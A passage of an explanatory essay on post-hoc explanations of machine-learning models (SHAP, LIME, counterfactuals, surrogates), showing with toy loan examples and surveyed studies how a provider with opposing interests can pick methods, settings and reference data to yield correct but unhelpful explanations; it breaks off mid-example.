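# Post-hoc explanations of AI models when the explainer has something to hide

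## Post-hoc explanations and the interests of those who give and receive them

A post-hoc explanation describes why a trained machine-learning model gave an output. It is produced after training and is separate from the model. Banks, employers and hospitals use models that are too complicated to read, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Post-hoc methods give some account of what those models do without anyone having to simplify or publish them. In the usual example, a bank's model scores a loan application, the bank turns it down, and the applicant asks why. The bank produces the explanation from its own model and chooses the method and settings.

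The applicant may want the answer for more than one reason. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justification, which concerns the use of the model itself; recourse, which concerns how to get a better decision next time; and contestability, which concerns whether this decision was wrong. In the European Union, the bank may also have a legal duty to answer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, according to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), adds a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including credit scoring, start only on 2 December 2027, the law firm Cobalt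 reports.

### Four kinds of explanation

A toy model is enough to show what the main methods do. Suppose a bank computes

refusal score = 2 × (low-income flag) + 3 × (postcode flag)

The first flag is 1 if the applicant's income is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the applicant lives in one of a list of postcodes, and 0 otherwise. The bank refuses anyone who scores 4 or more, which in practice means anyone with both flags. Of its last 100 applicants, 20 had low incomes, 40 lived in the listed postcodes, and 15 were in both groups. Our applicant has both flags, scores 5 and is refused. The rule is short enough to understand without a post-hoc method, so a reader can check each explanation against it.

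Two of the four methods produce attributions, which are numbers for how much each input feature (here, income and postcode) contributed to the output. The better known is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based on the Shapley value, an older idea from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the Shapley value using a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's fair share is how much profit rises when they join, averaged over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. SHAP treats the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit.

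SHAP takes in the model, the case to explain and a set of reference data, meaning the cases with which the method compares this one. It starts from the model's average output over the reference data. It then puts in the applicant's own values, one feature at a time, and records how far the average moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on which features went in earlier, the method averages over every possible order. For feature $j$ in a set of features $D$ the result is

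$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have values from the reference data. The fraction is just the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. What comes out is one number per feature, and the numbers add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average one.

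For a linear model the order makes no difference and the sum collapses to a formula that fits on one line:

attribution of feature $j$ = weight of $j$ × (the applicant's value of $j$ − the mean of $j$ in the reference data)

With the bank's 100 past applicants as reference data, the postcode flag has a mean of 0.4, so its attribution is 3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8. The low-income flag has a mean of 0.2, so its attribution is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. The two attributions add up to 3.4, which is the applicant's score of 5 minus the average score of 1.6.

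Averaging over orders matters when the model is not linear, as with the bank's yes-or-no decision. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average over the past applicants is 0.15. If all of them are first given a low income, the bank refuses the 40 in the listed postcodes, and the average rises by 0.25. Moving everyone into a listed postcode then adds the remaining 0.60. In the opposite order, the postcode adds only 0.05 and income adds 0.80. Averaging the two orders gives 0.525 for income and 0.325 for the postcode. So the postcode contributes more to the score and income contributes more to the decision, though both pairs of numbers are correct SHAP values for the same applicant and the same rule.

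Lundberg and Lee's main theorem does not rule out this sort of thing. They proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three reasonable conditions, among them that the attributions add up to the output and that a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution to the model rises. But the theorem takes $v$ as given and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, leaves open how to fill in the absent features. The usual "marginal" version, used above, draws them from the reference data regardless of what the applicant is like. A "conditional" version draws them only from cases that resemble the applicant in the features already present. This version spreads credit over correlated features, including ones that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model in which body mass index got high importance although it was not an input. The one-line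 formula is for the marginal version, but *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that it also holds for the conditional version if the features are independent. Under either version, the attributions change with the reference data, which the bank normally picks.

LIME gives out the same kind of thing by another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to treat the model as a black box, so it takes in a single case and the ability to run the model on other inputs. The method makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. The coefficients of that small model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

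$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$ near the case $x$, $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features. In an example from the paper, a model diagnoses flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The loan score is already linear, so LIME without a complexity penalty would return its weights, 2 for income and 3 for the postcode. SHAP gave 1.6 and 1.8. Both results are correct, because LIME's number is the slope and SHAP's is the slope multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average.

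A surrogate is a simple model that the provider fits to imitate a complex one and shows in its place. The provider fits it to the complex model's outputs on a set of cases, and it takes a readable form, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules. LIME's small linear model is also a surrogate, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it, but it imitates the complex model well only near a single case. A surrogate in the ordinary sense covers every applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) therefore classes surrogates as global explanations, which concern the whole model, and SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as local explanations, which concern one decision.

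The standard measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. The surrogate "refuse everyone with a low income" refuses 20 of the bank's 100 past applicants. The real rule refuses 15 of those 20 and nobody else, so the two agree on 95 applicants and the surrogate's fidelity is 95%. The surrogate leaves out postcodes, although the bank never refuses anyone outside the listed ones.

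A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. The method searches for a case that is close to the original, by some measure of distance, but gets the opposite decision from the model. The bank would have approved our applicant's loan if the income had been above the line, for a score of 3, or if the address had been elsewhere, for a score of 2. Both explanations are true, but an applicant who hears only the first will not learn that the address mattered. The Court of Justice accepted that an explanation of this kind, which tells people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result, could be transparent enough, whereas a complex formula would not be.

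### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the value of a post-hoc explanation depends heavily on who produces it and why, even though the calculation does not. They observed that machine-learning papers on explanation mostly assume that everyone involved wants the same thing, while lawyers and legislators mostly have disputes in mind.

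Their account distinguishes a few roles. The creator builds the system and uses it to support decisions. Developer and user count as one party here, on the grounds that they usually have the same interests. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns. The provider, typically the creator, gives the explanation. The recipient gets it, and may be the decision subject or an examiner, whose task is to check the model or its explanations for others.

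In a cooperative setting, the provider and recipient of an explanation share a goal. A developer debugging a model is both provider and recipient, and scientists looking for patterns in their own data are in much the same position. Bordt and colleagues add the example of a company that builds a support system for detecting skin cancer and works closely with the doctors who will use it. If several explanations are available, such a provider will look for the most helpful one. In an adversarial setting, the two parties' interests conflict. The examples are applications for loans, jobs and university places, and decisions about bail and sentencing. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to use the explanation against it has little reason to give a helpful one. The obvious motive is to hide discrimination, but Goethals and colleagues also list avoiding blame for a poor model, promoting the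 provider's own beliefs, and making a profit.

In the dispute behind the Court of Justice ruling, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her implied very good credit standing. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear indications that this information was contrary to the facts. The agency may not have meant to mislead her, as the ruling leaves open whether she had never received the profile that the operator used. But she had no way to find out, and citing trade secrets, the agency saw no duty to tell her more.

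Many settings are mixed, so the two-way division is best read as a scale. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". They also note that repetition matters. A provider who will face the same recipient again, such as a company that supplies a hospital for years, has a reason to explain well because explaining badly loses trust. That reason is absent in a one-off exchange, as when a loan applicant may deal with the bank only once.

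The same two parties can also have shared interests on one question and conflicting interests on another. A bank wants borrowers who repay, so it may be happy to tell an applicant truthfully which debts to clear before applying again. But if the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank gains nothing from being candid about the role of postcodes. Recourse is therefore often closer to the cooperative end of the range than contestability is. Similarly, Goethals and colleagues, drawing on other researchers' work with loan applications, note that having many possible explanations can benefit the applicant, provided the bank hands over several of them. Even when the provider has the best intentions, however, many explanations carry no information that the recipient can act on, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025).

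Bordt and colleagues consider adversarial settings, where the provider of an explanation and its recipient have opposing interests. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so many different post-hoc explanations of the same decision are equally defensible. The provider can give whichever one suits it, and an outsider will have great trouble showing that the choice was improper. Post-hoc explanations therefore cannot deliver the transparency that legislators hope for in such settings, however useful they are among people with a common goal. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations would do better to test the model directly.

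They confine the argument to explanations of single decisions by models trained on tabular data, where each input is a property of a person, such as age or income. They expect models that are simple enough to read without a post-hoc method to be harder to abuse, but they knew of no research that had tried it. The thesis does not depend on anyone lying, because, as Goethals and colleagues stress, an explanation the provider picks in this way is still technically correct. The bank in the toy example could truthfully send out the income-only surrogate, the counterfactual about income, or the SHAP values for the decision, and income would appear alone or first in each.

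### Explanations as evidence

An explanation may still be informative even if the provider can choose which one to give, just as an employer learns something from a job reference even though the candidate picked the referee. A standard measure of how much a piece of evidence tells us about a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence is worthless.

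Take the claim that the postcode played no part in a refusal, and let the evidence be an explanation in which income comes first. Say that a bank which fixed its method in advance would produce such an explanation 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Say that a bank which looks at the results before choosing would manage it 99% and 90% of the time. (The figures are invented.)

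Method fixed in advance: 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

Method chosen afterwards: 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

An applicant who starts out 50% confident in the claim should end up 75% confident in the first case and about 52% confident in the second, even though the sheet of numbers is the same.

The loss comes entirely from the denominator, which is how often a bank that did rely on the postcode could still produce a reassuring explanation. In these terms, Bordt and colleagues hold that free choice brings that probability close to the probability for a bank with nothing to hide. How close it gets in practice depends on how much choice the provider really has and what the recipient knows about how it chose.

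## What explanations do for a developer who wants the truth

Bordt and colleagues treat a developer debugging her own model as the standard cooperative case. She wants to know why the model makes mistakes, or whether it gets right answers for bad reasons. She has the model and the training data, and nothing to gain from fooling herself.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Suppose a developer at the bank in the toy example wants to know whether the model relies on postcodes. SHAP ranks the postcode first if she explains the score, and income first if she explains the decision. A rejected applicant might receive only one of these results, but the developer can produce both, see that they disagree, and treat each as a hypothesis. She then takes an applicant with both flags, changes only the postcode, and runs the model again. The refusal becomes an approval, so the postcode matters, whichever feature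 SHAP ranked first. She can also delete the postcode from the training data, retrain the model, and see which decisions change. She uses the explanations only to choose tests and bases her conclusion on the results, so a bad suggestion just wastes some of her time.

This argument works better for false alarms than for misses. If no explanation points to a flaw, the developer has no hypothesis to test, and she may release the model. She could test everything if the model had two inputs, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels. So the value of explanations in debugging depends largely on how often they reveal a flaw she did not already suspect.

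Explanations have sometimes shown developers that a model relies on the wrong thing. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. For images, an attribution method gives each pixel a number, and the numbers are displayed as a heatmap. One classifier's heatmaps for certain horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

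A neural network trained on the same photographs passed this test, and its heatmaps centred on the horse and rider. But it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories of picture without spotting this flaw. They found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters, and they confirmed it by changing the padding.

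Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the heatmap in a case like the horse tag is evidence of what a model has learned. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each had it, so it was no clue. In the last, the training pictures had no watermarks. Five common attribution methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance under all three conditions. Whether the watermark had been a clue or merely present in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in its importance. The methods mostly responded to bright or sharp-edged parts of the picture.

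Testing the models on changed data did expose the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks that had learned the clue scored 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 without it. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks scored 0.89 on both. The horse tag finding still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues cut and pasted the tag. Their two classifiers also produced different heatmaps for the same picture, so attributions can reflect what a model has learned, at least when the models are of very different kinds. But a developer who had seen only the bright corner would have had little more than a reason to run the test.

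### Tests with planted flaws

Success stories leave out the flaws that nobody found, so researchers sometimes plant a flaw and check whether the explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in a training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the animal were there, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut. Heatmaps from the 15 methods they tried highlighted the background. But when the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the one from a model that had learned the right label.

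They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. Most of those who saw heatmaps from the model with the background flaw noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place. Their median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the method, and some still recommended the model. Participants more firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

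The flaw in that experiment was easy to see. An engineer has a harder task when she receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the class associated with that signal.

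When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heatmaps showed it, but heatmaps of sound models often highlighted it too. For X-rays of hands, heatmaps from the flawed model scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to the correct answer, where 1 means identical. Heatmaps from the sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same answer. On images without the tag, the heatmaps did not reveal the problem. No method reliably exposed the blurred background.

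The study also asked 200 participants to rate classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. They tested an attribution method, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes, and a method that lists the most influential training examples. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

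| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the flawed model. Attributions and named concepts each lowered its rating by a point, to 3, and left the sound model's rating unchanged. But a 3 is neutral, and a developer who feels neutral about a model may well release it. Even with a warning, only named concepts brought the flawed model's rating down to 2.

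*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied to the paper within the year. It proposed a different way to measure whether a method can detect an unknown shortcut, and argued that some methods may be effective after all. This claim is about the information in the explanations, which people can still fail to use, as the participants who saw the misplaced highlighting did.

Newer user studies had similar results, although they mostly concern people other than developers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations whose correctness the researchers controlled. They did worse when the explanations were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that explanations based on Shapley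 values made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative heatmaps made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than they were with no explanation.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), a small study, is more encouraging. Its 42 participants worked with a deliberately weakened model of bicycle rentals and saw how each feature affected the prediction. When later asked to pick out the regions where the model went wrong, they were right 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Their own forecasts were also more accurate than the model's. However, the model was simple enough to read without a post-hoc method, and participants had practised on cases where they learned the true number of rentals. Every participant saw explanations,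 so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed.

Researchers are also trying to improve the methods and rely less on people inspecting heatmaps. The method in *Hide and Seek* (2026) assigns importance to concepts instead of pixels. As its developers planted a shortcut in more of the training images, the importance of the real concepts fell roughly in step with the model's reliance on them (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets). *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) replaces inspection of single images with statistical tests over a whole dataset. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) hands the whole search to an AI agent, which lists hypotheses about a classifier's biases, runs experiments and revises the list. If such agents work well, developers should miss fewer flaws, since an agent can test far more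 hypotheses than a person would.

### Explanations as applied statistics

The mixed results make more sense on a view put forward by Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. A mean reduces a large set of numbers to a single one. In the same way, they argue, a post-hoc explanation reduces a complicated model to a few numbers. Formally, it is a function

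$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

that takes a model $f$, a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}$ and a case $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. SHAP and LIME fit this definition, but so do a model's error rate and measures of its fairness. Nothing in the mathematics makes some of these "explanations" and the others not.

On this view, a statistic needs an interpretation, meaning a clear relationship to a question that somebody wants answered. A counterfactual explanation has one, because it answers "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" for the case at hand. Attributions mostly lack one. They are supposed to show which features are important, but the methods give such different answers that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. In the toy example, LIME and SHAP give the postcode different numbers, and the question "how important is the postcode?" is too vague for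 anyone to choose between them.

A developer should start with a specific question and use the statistic that answers it. To find out whether a model treats two groups equally, a fairness measure is direct and an attribution is a poor substitute. If the measure shows that the model is unfair, attributions may help the developer work out why. The guidance from the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is similarly specific: to confirm a suspected visible shortcut, compute attributions on inputs that contain it, for the class it is supposed to indicate. Changing the input is still the better test, because attributions can give false alarms.

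This view also implies that explanations, like p-values, are mainly for experts, and even p-values are often misread. The main alternative is that a model's explanations should work like a person's account of their own behaviour and give users a general understanding or trust. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg consider the resemblance superficial. An interview study in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) gives them some support. Nine people read explanations of a credit model's outputs. When an explanation did not cover what they wanted to know, they often made up assumptions about how it worked and read an answer into it. More explanations did not reliably correct these misreadings. But in a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot helped by pointing out what an explanation could not show and supplying another that could. So lay users may be able to use explanations if someone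 states the question for them.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single explanation of a sufficiently complex model can be uninformative, but a developer has the further advantage that she can follow it with as many queries as she likes.

### Selection in good faith

All this assumes that the developer tests what the explanations suggest, including suggestions she dislikes. Practitioners do not always do this. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) showed pairs of explanations to 25 practitioners, about half of them from industry. Both explanations in a pair were for the same prediction by the same model, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

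The researchers then asked participants which explanation they would rely on, and why. Participants chose an explanation because of the method's theory or how recent it was in 33% of cases, because it fitted their intuition better in 32%, and because LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data in 23%. Fourteen participants had met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, about a third had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two mentioned a measure such as fidelity.

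Choosing an explanation by intuition is especially unfortunate in debugging. The developer is looking for model behavior she doesn't expect, so an explanation that reveals it will look wrong to her, and she will discard it if she chooses the one that looks right. She may also have spent months on the model and formed a view of how it works. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that data scientists in this position more readily accept explanations that match what they already believe.

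Statisticians know that an analyst who makes choices after seeing the data can reach a false result without meaning to mislead anyone. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) apply this to explanations. X-hacking means choosing a model because of the explanation it gives, from among models that perform well enough to be defended. They note that automated tools for building models make it easy to end up with a desirable explanation "deliberately or not".

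A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the developer's habits. Suppose each of three methods gives a reassuring explanation 90% of the time for a sound model and 50% of the time for a flawed one, and that the methods err independently. One developer runs all three and is reassured only if every explanation looks fine. Another tries them in turn and stops at the first explanation that looks fine, assuming the earlier methods must have been badly configured.

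Reassured only by all three: 0.90³ / 0.50³ = 0.729 / 0.125 ≈ 5.8

Reassured by any of the three: (1 − 0.10³) / (1 − 0.50³) = 0.999 / 0.875 ≈ 1.1

These are likelihood ratios for the claim that the model is sound. The first developer will lose some time investigating 27% of sound models unnecessarily. The second developer meant no harm, but her reassurance provides about as little evidence as that of the bank that chose its method after seeing the results.

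## Choosing the method, its settings and the comparison data

A bank can deliberately run several explanation methods and keep the one whose results it likes, as the second developer did by accident. It could also change the model, but it does not need to, because it also chooses the explanation method, the method's settings and, for SHAP and some counterfactual methods, the reference data.

### Why no attribution is the true one

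Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single correct attribution. If they are right, an examiner has no correct answer to compare the bank's figures with. In the toy example, the bank refused our applicant for having both flags, and would have approved the loan if either had been missing. That explains the decision completely without dividing the refusal between income and the postcode. SHAP divided it into 0.525 and 0.325, but only by adding a rule for sharing out credit and a group of 100 people to compare the applicant with. A different rule or group would give a different division.

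In the toy example, anyone can ignore the attributions and read the rule, but that is impossible with a large neural network. Bordt and colleagues hold that even an expert who studied such a model from the inside would find several reasonable ways to summarise it, but no true division of credit among its features. These ways include LIME, SHAP and retraining the model without some of the features. They liken the problem to clustering, where a program sorts data into groups that nobody defined in advance. One program might sort a shop's customers by age and another by spending, and it makes little sense to ask which is more correct.

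*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, also concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. This would help a researcher who wants readers to understand a result. But a bank could complete the checklist honestly for whichever method it had picked, so the checklist helps recipients only if they can interpret the answers.

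### How much the methods disagree

In practice, the choice of attribution method can change how a decision is explained. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 87% of the people in a test set. They explained its output for one person with two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a method that derives attributions from counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while the counterfactual method gave the most to capital gains. In a similar comparison, SHAP and LIME gave nearly the same attributions for some people and completely different ones for others. A provider therefore has more choice of explanation for some decisions than for others.

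*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* measured disagreement on a larger scale. Before the experiment on choosing between explanations, it interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They mostly judged agreement by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. All but one thought the features' scores could not be compared, because LIME and SHAP use different units.

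The researchers then applied six methods to eight models, using data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, they used each method to rank all seven features by importance and calculated rank correlations between the methods. These are 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to reverse the other. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger for the loan data, which had 20 features, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for a much simpler model. Random variation in the calculations explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to settle. But some pairs of methods consistently agreed, and on photographs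 LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.9.

Defenders of these methods can argue that the methods don't really disagree, because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues accept this and say it is their point. Two methods that answer different questions can both be right, so an examiner can't show that the bank made an error by picking one, as they could if the methods gave conflicting answers to the same question. The defence helps a recipient who can insist on a particular question, but an applicant who simply asks "why?" leaves the choice of question to the bank.

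Counterfactual explanations give a provider even more choice, since a single method can find many of them for the same person. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of model and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant in a German loan dataset with 20 features. All of them are true, and the researchers see no principled way to choose among them. Goethals and colleagues compared several counterfactual algorithms on one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another only that for other investments, and a third all 14 features, including sex. By switching between algorithms, a provider could include any feature in this applicant's explanation.

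### Settings within one method

After choosing a method, a provider must still choose its settings. LIME's bandwidth determines how close an altered copy must be to the original case to count for much. Suppose a different bank refuses everyone who earns less than €20,000, and an applicant who earns €12,000 asks why. If LIME counts only copies within €5,000 of the applicant's income, the model refuses them all, so the slope is zero and income appears irrelevant. If it counts copies up to €15,000 away, the model approves those above €20,000, and income appears important. The narrow setting correctly shows that a small pay rise would not have helped, but the applicant could easily conclude that income played no part.

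With SHAP, the provider chooses a version. The marginal version gave our applicant's score attributions of 1.6 for income and 1.8 for the postcode. The conditional version gives a different result for the same score and the same 100 past applicants. Of the 20 past applicants with low incomes, 15 lived in the listed postcodes, so their average score was 2 + 3 × 0.75 = 4.25. Of the 40 in the listed postcodes, 15 had low incomes, so their average was 3 + 2 × 0.375 = 3.75. The average for everyone was 1.6, and our applicant scored 5. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can go in gives:

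Income: ½ × [(4.25 − 1.6) + (5 − 3.75)] = 1.95

Postcode: ½ × [(3.75 − 1.6) + (5 − 4.25)] = 1.45

Income now comes first. Most low-income applicants also live in a listed postcode, so the conditional version assigns part of the postcode's effect to income.

For counterfactuals, the main setting is the measure of distance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented example. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The bank's method finds five changed versions of her application that the model would have approved. If the method measures distance by the number of changed features, the closest version is a man with an income of €28,000 and everything else the same. If it instead scales every feature from 0 to 1 and uses straight-line distance,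 the closest is a woman of 31 with a permanent contract and an income of €26,000, who is slightly closer than the man (1.025 against 1.044). Both measures are standard, but only the first produces an explanation that mentions gender.

Some methods also give different results each time they run, so a provider may have several explanations to choose from even without changing a setting. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same trained models, with a new random sample of 100 reference cases each time. For a neural network trained on the records of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. An improved sampling method reduced this only to 32.0%. The attributions changed little between runs, but many features were nearly tied, so small changes altered their order. On two much smaller datasets,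 the usual leading feature ranked first in 96 to 97% of runs. The choice of method probably matters more than random variation between runs, at least for counterfactuals. When Hinns and colleagues tested a popular tool on census data, its versions differed more from each other than repeated runs of one version did.

### Reference data

The largest changes in the toy example come from the reference data. Suppose the bank goes back ten years instead of using its last 100 applicants. Over that period, 40% of applicants had low incomes and 25% lived in the listed postcodes. Among those in the listed postcodes, 20% had low incomes. The bank could compare our applicant with everyone, or only with applicants from the listed postcodes. Using the one-line formula for the marginal version:

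Compared with everyone: income 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, postcode 3 × (1 − 0.25) = 2.25

Compared with the listed postcodes: income 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6, postcode 3 × (1 − 1.0) = 0

The model is the same in every row of the table, but the postcode gets zero in the second comparison because everyone in it has the same postcode flag. The zero is a correct answer to "why did this applicant score worse than the neighbours?", and a bank could defend it as comparing like with like.

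| Method | Compared with | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Altered copies of the applicant | 2 | 3 |
| SHAP, marginal | Last 100 applicants | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| SHAP, conditional | Last 100 applicants | 1.95 | 1.45 |
| SHAP, marginal | All applicants in ten years | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| SHAP, marginal | Applicants from listed postcodes in ten years | 1.6 | 0 |

For a score like this one, an applicant who knows that the comparison group was everyone can conclude from a zero for the postcode that the postcode has no weight. But if the bank doesn't reveal the group, the applicant can't tell whether the bank ignores postcodes or relies on them heavily.

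Bordt and colleagues got a similar result with an artificial dataset containing two groups of people. Comparing a person with everyone, instead of only with their own group, moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. They also point out that lending, like many other fields, has no clear criteria for an appropriate dataset.

A related choice is how to represent each feature, for instance whether to give age in years or in ranges. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this with American census data in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. For one person, grouping ages into 12 ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model stayed the same. Across all the experiments, some of which retrained the model on the regrouped data, age moved by up to 20 places, and some groupings of racial categories reduced the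 importance of race to nearly zero.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found much smaller effects on rankings. The study explained a model's outputs for 120 people under six groupings of age, and measured how much the attributions varied when only the random seed changed. SHAP's attribution for age changed by a large amount compared with this variation for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the grouping, although the model's decision about them stayed the same. But the median rank correlation between features was above 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. LIME's attributions for age changed by more than its own random variation under only two of the six groupings, but LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP.

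The two studies are reasonably consistent. Patel's figures describe a typical person and a fixed model, while the most striking results in the earlier study are single cases and the largest changes, some of which may come from retrained models. A bank that must use one grouping for all its customers is closer to Patel's situation and would gain little from choosing which one. But if it can choose a grouping separately for each complaint, it only needs to change the complainant's explanation, even if the typical person's would stay the same.

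### Surrogates

The provider of a surrogate chooses its form, such as a decision tree or a linear model, and how complicated it may be. Many of the possible surrogates can fit almost equally well. Suppose a bank's model has many inputs besides its two flags, one for a low income and one for a listed postcode. Among its last 100 applicants, the bank refused all 40 who had both flags, five of the ten who had only a low income, five of the ten who had only a listed postcode, and none of the 40 who had neither.

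The surrogate "refuse everyone with a low income" agrees with the model on all 40 applicants with both flags, five of those with only a low income, five of those with only a listed postcode, and all 40 with neither:

40 + 5 + 5 + 40 = 90

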